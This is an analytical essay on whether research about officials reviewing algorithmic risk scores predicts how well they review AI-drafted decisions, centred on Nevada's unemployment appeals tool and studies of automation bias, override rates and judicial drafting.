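# Reviewing a risk score and reviewing an AI-drafted decision: does evidence from one predict the other?

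## What the reviewer is asked to check

Government agencies decide many individual cases, such as whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefits, whether a claim looks fraudulent, or whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many agencies use statistical software to help but usually leave the final decision to an official. This is called human review, or keeping a "human in the loop", and it is meant to let someone who knows the case catch the software's mistakes before they affect anyone.

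Until recently, the software mostly produced a number or a label for an official to review. Some agencies now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write the decision itself, so the official reviews a finished letter or ruling instead. Most research on human review predates this change, and its value for the new task depends partly on how different the two tasks are.

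### Two workflows

A risk score is a number or category that a statistical tool gives a case, such as a low, medium or high chance of fraud or harm. Suppose a benefits office uses one to look for fraud. The tool compares some facts about a claim with records of past claims and rates it "high". An official sees the rating, reads the payslips in the file, perhaps phones the employer, and forms a view. The official then writes the decision, including the facts and the reasons. If the official thinks the rating is wrong, the decision will be different but will take about as long to write.

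A drafted decision is a complete decision text that a language model writes for an official (the reviewer) to check and sign. The model processes the case record first, and the reviewer then receives all at once the outcome, the facts, the rules that apply and why they lead to that outcome. The reviewer, who may be a caseworker, an appeals referee or a judge, can sign the text, edit it, or reject it and start again.

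A risk score such as "high" states no facts or reasons to check, so a reviewer can only test it by working through the case and seeing whether they agree. With a drafted decision, the reviewer can compare each stated fact with the record, look up each rule, and ask whether the rules and facts together support the outcome. The reviewer also has to ask whether the draft leaves out something important, and the text itself is little help with that.

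The minimum effort required also differs. An official given a score still has to write a decision, and it is hard to write reasons without reading some of the file, whereas an official given a draft only has to sign it. People disagree about how much this matters in practice.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) runs the state's unemployment insurance. A person who disagrees with a benefit decision can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony from all sides, and issues a written ruling within 30 days. DETR now uses a tool that runs on Google's AI to write the rulings. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* (The Nevada Independent, March 2026) gives the fullest account of how the tool works.

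The referee still conducts the hearing, which takes place over video. Software transcribes it, and the model receives the transcript and the documents in evidence. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, published in 2024 when DETR was still planning the system, the tool uses retrieval-augmented generation. This means it searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals and gives the language model what it finds. The model then writes its analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim.

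A referee who agrees with the result signs and issues it. If the referee disagrees, they revise the document and DETR investigates the discrepancy. These investigations could be a useful check on the tool or a small deterrent to disagreeing with it, depending on how DETR runs them.

Nevada DETR has described the tool more modestly. In *Transforming Public Service*, its 2025 entry for a state technology award, the agency wrote of "summaries" and "recommendations" and stressed that referees keep full authority over every decision. A referee who receives only a summary still has to write the ruling. But in the plan Gizmodo described, the referee signs the document the tool produces, and The Nevada Independent also described a ruling that needs the referee's sign-off, so the tool's output is a drafted decision.

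The referee's check may also be the last good chance to correct a mistake about the facts. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the model invents a fact and the referee signs the decision, a court may be unable to overturn it.

#### How long the review takes

DETR's estimates have changed over two years. The earliest appeared in *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* (The Nevada Independent, mid-2024), and the next in *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (Route Fifty, May 2025).

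| Date and source | Writing by hand | Tool's draft | Referee's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024, The Nevada Independent | three hours on average | within 5 minutes | no estimate |
| May 2025, Route Fifty | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| March 2026, The Nevada Independent | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

The figure "five minutes" appears in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but it covers different work. In 2024 and 2026 it means the time the tool needs to produce a ruling. In 2025 Carl Stanfield, DETR's chief information officer, used it for the whole job: two minutes for the tool and at least three for the referee. By 2026 the agency estimated that the review alone would take two to ten times Stanfield's figure. The later estimate is probably better because it followed much more testing, but it still predates the launch.

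On the 2026 figures, draft and review together take 15 to 35 minutes. That saves roughly two and a half hours on a case that used to take three, but it saves nothing on a case that used to take ten minutes, and the referee may spend longer than before. The consultant Bryan Driscoll made a similar point in *Wrong answers, faster*, a 2026 opinion column in The Nevada Independent.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services went further and told Gizmodo that the time savings appear only if the review is very cursory. That looks too strong for long cases, where even a half-hour review leaves most of the saving in place. But long cases also have the most to check. Stanfield himself said that a hearing can last up to five hours, and nobody rereads a transcript that long in thirty minutes. His answer, in Route Fifty, was that referees took part in the hearing and so know what they are looking for. This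 is a real advantage, because a reviewer who has only the paper file would have no memory of the testimony to compare with the draft.

The claims about speed from 2025 need some care. DETR claimed in its award entry that turnaround times fell by up to 75 percent, and Route Fifty reported the equivalent figure, that approvals had become four times faster. Both described the tool as already in use, but in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that DETR would start using it "in the coming weeks", after accuracy problems had delayed it. The 2025 figures may have come from a trial. The tool also can't explain much of the drop in the appeals backlog, which had already fallen from more than 40,000 cases to under 5,000 when Gizmodo's article appeared, months before the planned launch.

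#### The 90 percent test

The state's contract with Google, which officials approved in August 2024, required a 90 percent success rate. To measure this, DETR ran the tool on old appeals, and state workers judged whether its decisions were correct. The Nevada Independent reported that the state wanted the true rate to be "a bit higher".

This tests the quality of the drafts, not whether a referee with a stack of new cases would find the one bad draft in ten. It also relies on the state workers' judgment, so an error they overlooked would count as a success. And if a draft reaches the right outcome but cites the wrong statute, its score depends on what the workers took "correct" to mean.

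In testing, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes failed to gather information from all of the appeal documents. DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, said the agency had fixed both faults. A referee could catch the first by looking up the statute the draft cites, but catching the second would require remembering that the skipped document exists, because the draft may read perfectly well without it.

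#### Where things stood at the end of 2026

DETR went ahead with the technology and had begun using it for appeals by September 2026, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said there had been no review of cases where the system had failed or where staff had trusted it too much. DETR had planned for a committee to monitor the live system every quarter, so it may be doing some internal checks, but Neal's complaint suggests that lawmakers have not seen the results. In August, a legislative committee voted to pursue an oversight bill, which the legislature will take up in the session that begins on February 1, 2027.

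So Nevada has a required accuracy rate for the drafts and, as far as lawmakers know, no measure of the people who check them.

### What counts as a good review

A reviewer overrides the tool by choosing a different outcome from the one it proposed. The override rate is the share of all outputs that reviewers override. It is the easiest thing for an agency to count because the agency only needs to keep the tool's proposal next to the final decision, and doesn't need to know which was right.

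The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, is harder to measure because someone has to establish which outputs were wrong. Counting mistaken overrides, where the reviewer changes a correct output into a wrong decision, requires the same information.

These measures can give very different results. In an invented example, two offices each receive 1,000 drafts from a tool that exactly meets Nevada's contractual minimum, so 100 drafts propose the wrong outcome and 900 the right one. Reviewers in each office change the outcome in 80 cases.

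| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | 80 | 80 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong drafts fixed | 60 | 20 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% |
| Right drafts spoiled (mistaken overrides) | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 60 | 140 |

Office A began with 100 errors, removed 60 and added 20, which left 60. Office B removed 20 and added 60, which left 140. Claimants in Office B would have done better if the office had sent out every draft unread. A manager who saw only the override rate could not tell the offices apart.

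The general rule is short. Let *W* be the number of wrong drafts, *C* the number of those that reviewers correct, and *M* the number of mistaken overrides. If every change either fixes a draft or spoils one, then

errors after review = *W* − *C* + *M*

and review reduces errors only when *C* is larger than *M*, which means that more than half of the overrides have to be right. In Office A three quarters of them were, and in Office B one quarter. With 100 wrong drafts and 80 changes, the final number of errors could be anything from 20, if every change was a correction, to 180, if every change was a mistake.

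An override rate is therefore not good or bad in itself. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts had been wrong, at least 70 of the 80 changes would have been mistakes, and the office would be doing harm while appearing vigilant. A rate of 1 percent might mean that reviewers are not paying attention, or that the tool is nearly always right and they are catching the exceptions. The override rate also does not count the useful work a referee does by correcting a false statement in a draft without changing the outcome, so edited text needs other measures as well.

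Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a machine's output when it is correct. An office can have both problems at once: Office B let 80 wrong drafts through and threw out 60 good ones. Its staff lack the ability to tell good drafts from bad, so asking them to trust the tool less might only produce more mistaken overrides.

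A referee may check a draft carefully and still miss a mistake because the record is confusing or the law is obscure, so a missed error does not prove automation bias either. Office A's referees may have missed the 40 wrong drafts because they read hurriedly, because the cases were hard, or both, and we cannot tell which from the totals alone. More time per case might help with hurried reading, while hard cases might need better training or a second reader.

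### The question and four answers to it

There are four main answers to whether evidence on how officials review risk scores predicts how well they will review drafted decisions. People arguing about Nevada's tool have already used versions of all four.

One answer is that research on scores is a reasonable guide to what will happen with drafts, because people tend to handle a machine's advice in much the same way whether it comes as a number or as three pages of prose. Driscoll relies on this view in a column that applies research on automation bias directly to DETR's referees.

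Drafts may also be harder to review than scores. Polished text may hide errors, and a reviewer who sees a finished ruling may be less likely to reach a different one. If so, relying on the evidence from scores would lead us to overestimate how well people will review drafts. Driscoll also argues that drafts are harder to review, because errors are hard to catch in output that reads as authoritative.

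Others would say that drafts are easier to review because, unlike a bare score, a draft gives facts and reasons that a reader can test. Stanfield defends the Nevada system on similar grounds, arguing that the referee attended the hearing, can see which law the tool relied on, and can verify it. On this view, the evidence from scores is too pessimistic about how well people can review drafts.

The last answer is that the workplace matters more than the format. Reviewers' time, the consequences of disagreeing with the tool, and whether anyone checks their work would then explain more than whether they review a number or a text. Shah's worry about shortcuts fits this answer, as does Driscoll's remark that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes the bottleneck. If this is right, a study of how people review scores could predict how they review drafts quite well when the two offices run alike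 and badly when they don't.

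## The case that evidence from scores carries over

One reason to think the evidence carries over is that reviewers bring the same habits to both tasks. With a score or a draft, an official has to decide whether to trust the output or spend time checking it. Some officials trust software until it fails, some distrust it from the start, and some look closely only when the output surprises them. A caseworker who has approved risk scores for ten years will probably keep those habits when the agency buys a language model to draft decisions.

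*‘Just like I thought’* (2023), an article about Dutch police officers, reports that automation bias also occurs in aviation and health care, which gives the argument some support. A cockpit warning, a suggested diagnosis and a fraud score are very different kinds of output. If people rely too heavily on all three, anyone who thinks they would treat an AI-drafted decision differently needs to explain why.

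This view makes testable predictions. If habit drives review, a given person should agree with a machine about equally often whether the machine is good or bad. Studies of language models should find the same mixture of missed errors and mistaken overrides that researchers found with scores. Override rates differ widely between studies of scores, but this is compatible with the view because it does not require every office to have the same rate.

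### What officials did with scores

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a tool that sorted unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined the help they could get. The tool filled in eight answers on a 24-question form from existing records, and a caseworker entered the other 16 during an interview. The tool scored the answers and proposed a profile. The caseworker made the final choice but had to justify it only if it differed from the tool's proposal.

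People in profile III could apply for very little, and they made up 33 percent of the unemployed, according to figures that HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, published in January 2018. Although a lot depended on the profile, caseworkers changed fewer than 4 percent of those proposed. A figure of under 1 percent also circulates, for instance in *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, which takes it from earlier work.

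In an official evaluation, 44 percent of staff called the tool useless for their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Staff still rarely overrode it. People often cite the Polish case as proof that officials rubber-stamp whatever a computer proposes, and this pattern does look like rubber-stamping.

But the override rate misses some of the disagreement. Caseworkers entered most of the answers themselves, and some who disliked the likely result entered different answers. The tool would then propose the profile they wanted, with no override to record. GISWatch also reported that many staff treated the computer as the final decision maker, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment.

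No one can calculate a catch rate for Poland either, because there was no correct profile to compare with the tool's. The ministry had adjusted the formula to put about 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others, without estimating anyone's chances of finding work. The government dropped the tool in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against the law behind it. *How Context Matters*, a July 2025 paper on the same tool, found that policy, organisation, professional standards and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it, which makes it harder to explain the low override rate by habit alone.

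Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode their tool far more often. They answer a hotline and decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. If a report scored 18 or higher for the risk that a child would be removed from home, the tool labelled it a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

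A fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores they did see across 11,802 reports.

Workers overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, on 34 percent of the reports that carried it and 43 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the others. Social workers who then visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range, so the workers had found real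 problems that the score understated.

The 43 percent is only an approximate catch rate, because a "wrong" label means only that the tool would have produced a lower score with the right data, and some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. The workers did not ignore the tool. After the launch, the share of the highest-risk reports that they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent, while the share for all reports stayed at about 45 percent. This matters because someone who ignored the tool and read the file would also appear to correct its mistakes, since the file contained the history that the tool had missed. The workers seem to have used the score while keeping their own view of the case.

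De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that this was because workers could still hear the call and open the original records, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who start after a tool arrives may not have that earlier experience. Later research in child welfare suggested that workers' overrides can also reduce racial disparities.

Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial have had less success. Their overrides are hard to evaluate, because if a judge jails someone, nobody can find out whether that person would have missed court or broken the law if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed statistical methods for this problem and applied them to bail decisions in a US city. They found that 90 percent of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it,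 and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness.

These judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but it did not help most of them. The 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies* has the same result.

In a follow-up, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges facing competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they returned to normal. The rate of pretrial misconduct barely changed. So the same judges can treat the same kind of advice differently within a few months, which suggests that their habits change with the pressure on them.

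The content of the advice matters too. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments in the Netherlands in which people saw a prediction about a teacher's performance alongside evidence that contradicted it. Some were told the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The study found no automation bias, meaning that participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert.

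A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

The evidence for selective adherence does not extend to officials. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with civil servants, they found no selective adherence and, again, no automation bias. They ran it shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had played a part, and suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to such bias. It is unclear whether selective adherence would appear among officials as memories of the scandal fade.

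The Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’* also judged advice by its content. When using a realistic mock predictive-policing system, they trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. Adding explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers who judge advice this way could correct bad recommendations if their own judgment is good, but would reject good ones if it is poor.

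This helps explain some of the disagreement. Allegheny's workers caught errors by using independent information that was often better than the tool's. Most of the judges also had their own views, but those views led them to worse decisions than the algorithm's. Defenders of the carry-over view therefore can't apply one override rate from this research to drafts. They can still say that reviewers compare a machine's output with what they already believe, and that the quality of the review depends on how good those beliefs are. This could be just as true when the output is a drafted ruling.

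### When the advice comes from a language model

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who work with benefit rules can tell good chatbot advice from bad. The participants were 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, with about four years of experience on average. They help people apply for many kinds of assistance, including food stamps.

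Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions were meant to be hard. The researchers based them on mistakes that state agencies commonly make, and two experts checked each answer. Each question had four or five options, so guessing would give a score of 20 to 25 percent.

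The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. They prepared a correct and an incorrect suggestion for each question in advance instead of using a live chatbot. This let them set ten levels of accuracy, from 53 percent (21 of 45 suggestions wrong) to 100 percent. The results do not go out of date when chatbots improve, because an agency can look up the findings for its own tool's accuracy level.

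| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers | Their average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The suggestions raised the average score by 21 percentage points across all the chatbots. The gain was 8 points with the least accurate group of chatbots and 27 with the best. Anyone who wants to keep such tools away from caseworkers has to explain why clients should accept unaided advice that is wrong half the time.

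But the gains shrank as the chatbots improved. Caseworkers' scores began to fall behind the chatbots' accuracy when that accuracy reached about 80 percent, and the gap became large above 90 percent. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored 65 percent, compared with 22 percent for those without a chatbot. Every point they lost with the perfect chatbot came from rejecting a correct suggestion.

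The harm from wrong suggestions is easier to see question by question. For this comparison, the researchers used the 35 questions that at least some participants saw with a wrong suggestion. The table gives the share of caseworkers who answered correctly.

| Question difficulty | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Medium (11 questions) | 22% | 54% | 79% |
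| Hard (20 questions) | 13% | 22% | 68% |
| All 35 | 19% | 38% | 73% |

The bottom row gives something close to a catch rate. When the suggestion was wrong, caseworkers found the right answer 19 percent of the time. When it was right, they chose a wrong answer 27 percent of the time, which is a high rate of mistaken overrides. The invented Office B has the same combination.

Automation bias explains only part of the low catch rate. Without a suggestion, caseworkers got 38 percent of these questions right. So out of every 100 answers with a wrong suggestion, about 62 would probably have been wrong anyway, and the suggestion probably led to roughly 20 more errors. On the easy questions, where lack of knowledge was less of a problem, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers from 75 to 30 percent. That is the most worrying result in the study, but it comes from only four questions.

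The best evidence that habit matters is that caseworkers adjusted so little to the chatbot they had. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70 percent of suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots, or between early and late questions. Caseworkers who had agreed more often in the past were more likely to agree again. The researchers concluded that agreement depended mainly on a person's general tendency to agree, which is what we would expect if evidence from scores carries over.

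There are reasons to be careful with that conclusion. Participants spent a median of 37 seconds per question, so the whole assessment took roughly half an hour, which is little time to learn a tool's weaknesses. A referee who reads its drafts every day for a year might learn which subjects it gets wrong. The researchers also asked participants not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help, so a caseworker who doubted a suggestion could rely only on memory. Only 4 percent described themselves as very familiar with the material. A demanding attention check was failed by 37 percent, although excluding them produced similar results.

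A hiring experiment from 2025 found even closer agreement with AI advice. The University of Washington reported that its researchers asked 528 people online to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job. For each job, participants read five résumés and picked three people to interview. Two white men and two candidates who were Asian, Black or Hispanic were equally qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified and included to disguise the study's purpose.

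Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the simulated language model favoured one group, participants favoured that group too. When its recommendations were severely biased, including only candidates of one race, participants followed them about 90 percent of the time. Participants who first took an implicit association test, which aims to reveal unconscious bias, showed 13 percent less bias in their choices.

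It is hard to call any single choice in this experiment a mistake, although the result looks like strong evidence of automation bias. The four main candidates were equally good, so a participant who took the AI's suggestion did not end up with a worse one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would accept advice that was plainly wrong in the case in front of them. The harm appears only across many choices, when one group is repeatedly passed over. A benefits reviewer who sees one file at a time might miss the same pattern, however carefully they read each file.

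### From a suggested answer to a written decision

Both experiments changed where the advice came from but kept a simple format. The hiring participants saw recommended candidates, and the caseworkers saw a short suggested answer next to a question. Neither group received a drafted decision. The experiments show that familiar problems with machine advice persist when people believe a language model produced it, but not that those problems stay the same size when the advice is a drafted decision.

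Some of the differences would probably make drafts harder to override. A referee who rejects a draft has to write a new ruling, whereas in a multiple-choice test the right answer is always on the screen and takes one click to choose. Drafts may also contain more errors than a multiple-choice test would suggest. On a subset of 89 questions, the chatbot that inspired the caseworker study was 85 percent accurate in multiple-choice form and 76 percent accurate in free text.

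Other differences favour the referee, who can check the record and the law and has more than 37 seconds to do so. The caseworkers in Los Angeles do not decide who gets food stamps, whereas the adjudicators in a Colorado trial make official decisions. An official who must sign a ruling may take more care than someone answering a test. Because some differences favour the referee and others do the opposite, the catch rate for drafted decisions could be higher or lower than 19 percent.

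There is also direct evidence that format can change behaviour even when the information stays the same. Judges in Kentucky already saw a risk score for each defendant. From June 2011 they also received a recommendation, but only when the score fell below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, *Algorithmic Help*, 2023, a newsletter summary of the research). In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendation may have protected judges from blame if a release went badly, which would mean that incentives partly explain the effect.

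A defender of the carry-over view can accept this result and narrow the claim. Because a drafted decision always recommends an outcome, perhaps the evidence should come only from tools that also recommended one rather than just supplying a number. This restriction is sensible, but it does not produce a clear forecast. Poland's profiles and Allegheny's mandatory labels both proposed an outcome, and both systems made it harder to disagree than to agree, yet staff overrode 34 percent of the labels and fewer than 4 percent of the profiles.

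Unlike a score, a draft also gives reasons, and there is little evidence on how much this matters. Explanations did not change how far the Dutch police officers trusted the advice, which suggests that adding reasons to an output may have little effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues were less sure. Allegheny's tool showed a score without the data behind it, and they thought that displaying the data might have helped workers notice the false zeros, or might have led them to trust the summary and stop opening the original records. A drafted decision contains that kind of summary, so the habit of opening the records, which protected families in Allegheny, could weaken even if the reviewers were the same people.

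Finally, most risk scores predict the future, while most benefit rulings concern the past. A judge considering bail has to guess whether someone will return to court, which nobody can know yet. A referee has to decide why someone left a job and how the law applies, and the answer may be in the file. De-Arteaga and colleagues observed that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where people could in principle establish the truth, such as diagnosing a patient or a mechanical fault. Researchers have mostly studied the opposite problem, under-reliance, in prediction tasks. If the tasks themselves cause this difference, the bail research could make mistaken overrides look like the main danger when, for drafted rulings, the main danger is that referees sign errors they could have found.

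## Two opposing cases that drafts are different

Several judges and lawyers have argued that reviewing a finished text differs from reviewing a score, but they disagree about whether reviewing the text is harder or easier. They draw mostly on their own experience with colleagues' drafts and, more recently, AI tools.

### Why a draft might be harder to review

Tom Martin, who runs a legal software company and teaches law, describes a "First Draft Trap" in *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment* (2026). In his account, a lawyer who starts from an AI draft has already accepted its direction and framing of the case, usually without noticing that there was a choice. The lawyer then edits the draft, but Martin argues that "editing, no matter how rigorous, is not the same as thinking". He compares this with a senior partner's review of a junior's memo, which is valuable because the partner notices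 the argument that the memo leaves out.

Martin explains the trap by anchoring, the influence of a first figure, answer or draft on later judgment. In a 1974 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described people who watched a wheel stop at a random number and then gave estimates of unrelated quantities that were biased towards it. Martin expects a draft to have a stronger effect because it is plausible and well organised. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment used numbers, and a number on a wheel, unlike a draft, contains no argument in which a reader could find flaws. Martin is also writing for lawyers, who choose among many strategies. A benefits referee chooses among a few outcomes, so there are fewer alternatives that a draft could lead the referee to overlook.

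In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, argues that the problem begins before there is any outcome. She points out that a judge makes dozens of small choices before ruling, such as which filing to read first, how to order the events and which facts deserve most attention. Each of these "micro-judgments" makes some conclusions easier to reach. An AI system makes them all in seconds and returns a polished answer. She considers this "far more dangerous than hallucinations", the false statements that language models sometimes invent.

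An example helps explain her ranking. If a draft cites a case that doesn't exist, a reader can find that out by looking it up. But a draft about a dismissed worker might begin with the worker's third late arrival and mention only later that the employer had just changed the shifts. Every sentence may be true, so checking the facts wouldn't reveal that their order favors the employer.

In *Judging AI* (2025), Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, describes a similar experience. He asked an AI tool to draft an opinion in an election law case with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. The two sides disagreed about which legal test applied, and the draft used the one the plaintiffs wanted. Rodriguez had chosen the same test, but he suspected that the tool had picked it only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs, which is no reason to prefer a test. He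 was unusually well placed to judge the draft because he had already published his own ruling on those claims before he ran the experiment. A referee who starts from the draft has no ruling of their own to compare it with.

Rejecting a draft also means writing a new ruling, which is most of the work the agency bought the tool to avoid. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida whose court is testing AI, is more optimistic. He says in Wu (2026), *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that having a draft always takes less time than starting from scratch. But he was describing a judge who adds facts and case law to a draft, which is much easier when the draft already has the right outcome.

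Finally, drafts are hard to compare. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026), a paper on AI help with judging academic manuscripts, keeps the model's scores separate from its written explanations because scores mean the same thing from one manuscript to the next, while each explanation depends on its own manuscript. An official with a list of fraud scores can see at once that two similar claims got different ratings, but a referee who reads drafts one at a time would have to remember the earlier draft to notice the same kind of inconsistency.

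### Why a draft might be easier to review

The opposite argument is that a draft, unlike a bare score, gives the reviewer specific statements to correct. A drafted ruling might state that a worker quit on 3 March, that the law required her to complain to her employer first, and that she had not done so. A referee who remembers her describing a complaint can correct that one fact and check whether the outcome still follows.

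Jeffrey Ehrlich, a California appellate lawyer, has seen something like this in practice. *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* (Ehrlich, 2026) describes an appeals court in Riverside that sends both sides a tentative opinion in every appeal, a month or two before their lawyers argue about it in court. Ehrlich loves the system because he no longer has to guess what the judges are thinking and can respond to "a concrete analytical document". The judges sometimes discuss the tentative opinion as if none of them had helped to write it, probably because a staff attorney wrote most of it. He thinks such a court could switch to AI drafts quite easily and ask the lawyers what the analysis got wrong.

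This is a good example for the optimists, since the judges in Riverside do review complete drafts. But the parties help them, because at least one side in every appeal has a strong reason to find the errors and weeks in which to look. In Nevada the tool writes the ruling after the hearing, so the referee reviews it without hearing the parties argue about it. Ehrlich limits his argument to cases where the facts are settled, and says that trials where people dispute a witness's credibility raise different questions. Unemployment hearings often depend on such disputes. He also worries that a court that lacks time to write its own draft may also lack time to check one.

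A draft's structure could make it easier to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) criticises AI judges but sets out a strict format for drafts in the style of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. Each draft must name the exact legal basis, show how the facts meet or fail each condition, and discuss both sides' positions. The model may use only the facts and legal provisions that an earlier step extracted from the file, which is meant to stop it inventing any. A reviewer could then check the rule, the facts and the reasoning separately.

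Links to the evidence also help, because they make it much quicker to check what a draft contains. The tool Rodriguez tested linked its statements to the testimony behind them, so his staff could click through to the transcript when a summary looked thin. However, neither links nor a strict format will reveal a missing fact.

Invented cases are easy to spot with ordinary citation checks, as Ehrlich says, but someone has to do the checks. Wu reports that in 2025 two federal judges filed documents containing nonexistent cases and false quotations, and that attorneys had to alert them.

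The critics accept some AI help. Martin suggests asking the model for three ways to frame a problem, with the main weakness of each, before asking for any draft. Dominguez Braswell wants software that prompts the judge to frame the issue first, records the judge's first instinct, and brings it back later. She admits that a badly designed prompt could reinforce that instinct instead of testing it. Both ideas also take time, so an agency that bought the tool to save time will be reluctant to adopt them.

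### The opinion that "won't write"

Lawyers have long believed that writing out the reasons for a decision improves it. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, tells judges in its manual on opinions that "in the writing lies the test of the thinking that underlies it". When judges choose a result and then find they can't explain it in writing, they say it "won't write".

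Patricia Wald, then a federal appeals judge, described this in a 1995 article, *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric*. She wrote that it was not so unusual for a judge to change the reasoning, or even the result, halfway through an opinion. But she meant published opinions, which could take weeks or months. She thought that short, unpublished rulings, which courts often produced within hours to explain a result they had already settled on, invited "no backward looks or self-doubt". A routine benefit ruling is probably more like the short ones. If so, moving from rulings that officials write themselves to AI drafts may lose less of this discipline than the tradition suggests, because busy officials had little of it to begin with.

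The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described a second kind of discipline in his 1995 article "Giving Reasons" and again in his book *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A reason nearly always applies to more cases than the one being decided. If someone says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, we expect them to carry one the next time rain is forecast. Similarly, a referee who grants benefits because an employer cut a worker's hours in half is partly committed to granting them to the next worker in that position. Schauer compares this to making a promise. Someone who notices which other cases a reason covers may reconsider the decision.

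The legal realists, a group of sceptical American scholars, did not believe that reasons work this way. They argued that judges first sense the right result and then look for legal support, so the reasons in an opinion justify the decision but play little part in making it.

Psychology gives some support to both sides. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) reviewed the research and concluded that writing usually helps with decisions that need step-by-step logic. In one study, people who had to write a justification were less swayed by how a problem was worded. But in two other studies, people who had to write one became worse at telling good analogies from bad ones, apparently because they concentrated on similarities that were easy to put into words. Oldfather therefore suspected that writing could harm decisions that rest on impressions. *Within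 the Sound of Silence* raises the same worry about judging whether a witness is believable.

An unemployment appeal can involve both kinds of decision, because it can require applying a legal rule with several conditions and weighing two people's conflicting accounts. None of this research is extensive. Oldfather called it "exceptionally thin", and Stiglitz wrote in *Bureaucratic Reasoning* that official reason-giving "remains surprisingly unexamined empirically".

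#### When someone else writes the reasons

Most federal judges in the United States leave first drafts to their law clerks. Above the Law's *Should Judges Write Their Own Opinions* (2016) cites a study that put the share as high as 95 percent. Ehrlich sees AI as the next step, a faster clerk that tires less.

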